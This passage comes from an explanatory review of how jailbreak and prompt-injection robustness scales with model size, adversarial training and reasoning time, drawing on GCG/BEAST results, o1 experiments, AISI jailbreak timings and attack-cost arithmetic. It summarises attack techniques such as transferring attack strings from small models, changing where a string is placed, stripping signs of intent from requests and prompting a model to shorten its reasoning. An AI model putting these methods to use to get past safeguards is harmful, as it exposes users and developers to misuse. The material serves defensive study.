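| Pythia | GCG | Harmlessness | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | GCG | Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Pythia | GCG | Passwords | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pythia | GCG | Word length | +0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pythia | BEAST | Spam | +0.14 | 0.25 |
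| Pythia | BEAST | Harmlessness | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 | GCG | Spam | −0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 | GCG | Harmlessness | +0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | BEAST | Spam | +0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | BEAST | Harmlessness | −0.24 | 0.47 |

Eight of the twelve trends favour the defender, but only two of them fit the data well, and both come from one attack on one family of older models. On spam and harmlessness, the direction changes with the attack or the model family. Adversarial training might produce a more regular trend, but the table gives little support for extending any trend far beyond the models tested.

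The comparison also depends on the assumption that the attacker keeps using the same attack in the same place. Models trained against GCG held up well against BEAST and against a version of GCG with twice as many steps. When the attacker inserted the attack string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string went at the beginning, no size of model was reliably protected, although Howe and colleagues ran this compute-intensive test only once per model.

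Part of the increase in the attacker's compute also comes from running GCG on the large model itself. An attacker can avoid this by finding strings on a small open model and hoping they transfer to the large one. These strings often fail, but Ehghaghi and colleagues found that some work.

### Paying for more thought

Developers can also use more computation when the model answers. A reasoning model works through a problem in a private text before it replies, and longer reasoning takes more computation. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned under attack. They did not adversarially train the models for these tasks.

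In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Longer passages of misleading examples worked better, but at any fixed length the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the rate rose at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern. Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions planted in web pages to zero in most settings.

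For harmful requests, however, an attacking program allowed up to 25 attempts to get information about a forbidden subject succeeded within a few, no matter how long the model reasoned. It usually removed the sign of bad intent from the request, leaving a question that the model's rules might well allow it to answer. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the rules. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule only if the rule is clear about what it forbids.

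Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. They produced 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning time, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

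The attackers' cost roughly doubled from the lowest reasoning level to the highest, but barely changed across the middle three. Each level had only 20 successes, so small differences may be due to chance. The developer pays for adversarial training once, but pays for the extra reasoning on every request, and most requests are harmless. Longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too, though, so a developer may want to pay for some of it anyway.

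Attackers can also try to shorten a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this and made o1-mini considerably easier to attack, though the prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. They note that an operator could watch for unusually short reasoning.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found that more reasoning also made smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust. But when the attacker could see the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust, presumably because forbidden material has more places to appear in a longer text, even when the final answer is safe. Developers who publish their models' full reasoning, or release weights that let anyone read it, may therefore make their models less robust by having them reason for longer.

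*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, and that even light training on attacked data increases this benefit. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the training data, which would mean that adversarial training and longer reasoning work best together. Neither result shows what happens against an attacker trained to defeat the model, where the evidence is less encouraging. Yin and colleagues' attacker did almost as well against GPT-5.6-Terra at high reasoning effort as at low.

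### The record for image classifiers

Image classification has the longest record of robustness under a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8 to each pixel value, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% accuracy in 2017. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks classifiers by their accuracy under the automated tool AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues found AutoAttack too weak for some unusual defences, but it works well on adversarially trained networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74%, some three points above the previous best. This is about 28 points above the 2017 result, even though AutoAttack is a stronger test than the one Mądry and colleagues used.

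Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to predict how accuracy under attack depends on the size of the network and on the amount and quality of its training data. The laws predict that accuracy will grow slowly and level off at about 90%, and the researchers consider it impractical to get far beyond 74% by scaling alone. In a small test, people's accuracy also seemed to level off near 90%. Some changes within the attack limit alter a tiny picture so much that it no longer matches its label, so part of the gap below 100% comes from a fault in the threat model.

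Progress on ImageNet has taken very large training runs. According to Zaremba and colleagues, a 2024 network with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples, kept 71% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of at most 4, more than ten points above earlier work. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 83.9%, so the attack still lowered accuracy by about 13 points.

### Expert hours for deployed models

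Outsiders can't usually measure the computation needed to attack a commercial system, but they can measure how long attackers take. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safety rules in general instead of for one request. The time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts still found a way past the protections of every system they tested.

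*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the Institute, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours for models six months apart. The increase is large, but 7 hours is still only a day's work for one expert. The times also depend heavily on the subject. On one model, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, and those for other harms took about 10 minutes. That 30-fold gap is nearly as large as the gain between generations, so the headline figure doesn't apply to every kind of request.

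Davies attributes the gains to effort and investment in defences such as separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. More capable models were not much harder to break, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that size alone does not reliably protect a model. Systems with open weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

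### What automation does to the price

The hours spent on finding an attack are a fixed cost, which the attacker can spread over many uses. If finding it costs $F$ and each use costs $c$, then $n$ uses cost on average

$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

At an invented rate of $100 an hour, seven hours cost $700. That may deter an attacker who has a single request, but spread over 1,000 requests it adds only 70 cents to each. A developer can raise the average cost per request by making the attack harder to find, or by noticing and blocking it quickly, which keeps $n$ small.

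Automated attackers reduce $F$ by replacing expert time with computation. On a single graphics processor, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran PAIR against 200 requests, with up to ten steps each, in half an hour to an hour, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. GCG took 3 to 10 hours, or one to three minutes per request. The targets were small open models, and stronger ones take far more computation to attack. OpenAI spent about as much on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and in the nine Go rounds the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defenders. People still find attacks that automated searches miss, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' competition. Expert hours therefore remain a useful measure, but figures from people working unaided will increasingly overstate the effort required of an attacker with good software.

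Developers benefit from the same software because finding attacks to train on can account for much of the cost of adversarial training. Suppose a defender spends 80 units on finding attacks and 20 on the training itself, and better software cuts the cost of finding attacks to a tenth. The defender's total cost falls from 100 to 28, while the attacker's cost falls to a tenth of what it was. If the defender still spends 100 units, it can afford about 3.6 times as much training. If the returns are less than proportional, like those Howe and colleagues measured, the extra training would multiply the attacker's cost by less than 3.6, which is too little to offset the tenfold fall.

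The defender would do better with a search method that the attacker can't use. Latent adversarial training is one candidate, since it requires access to the model's internal signals, and it finds training examples with less compute than GCG. Howe and colleagues think it could shift the scaling trends in the defender's favour, but they did not test this.
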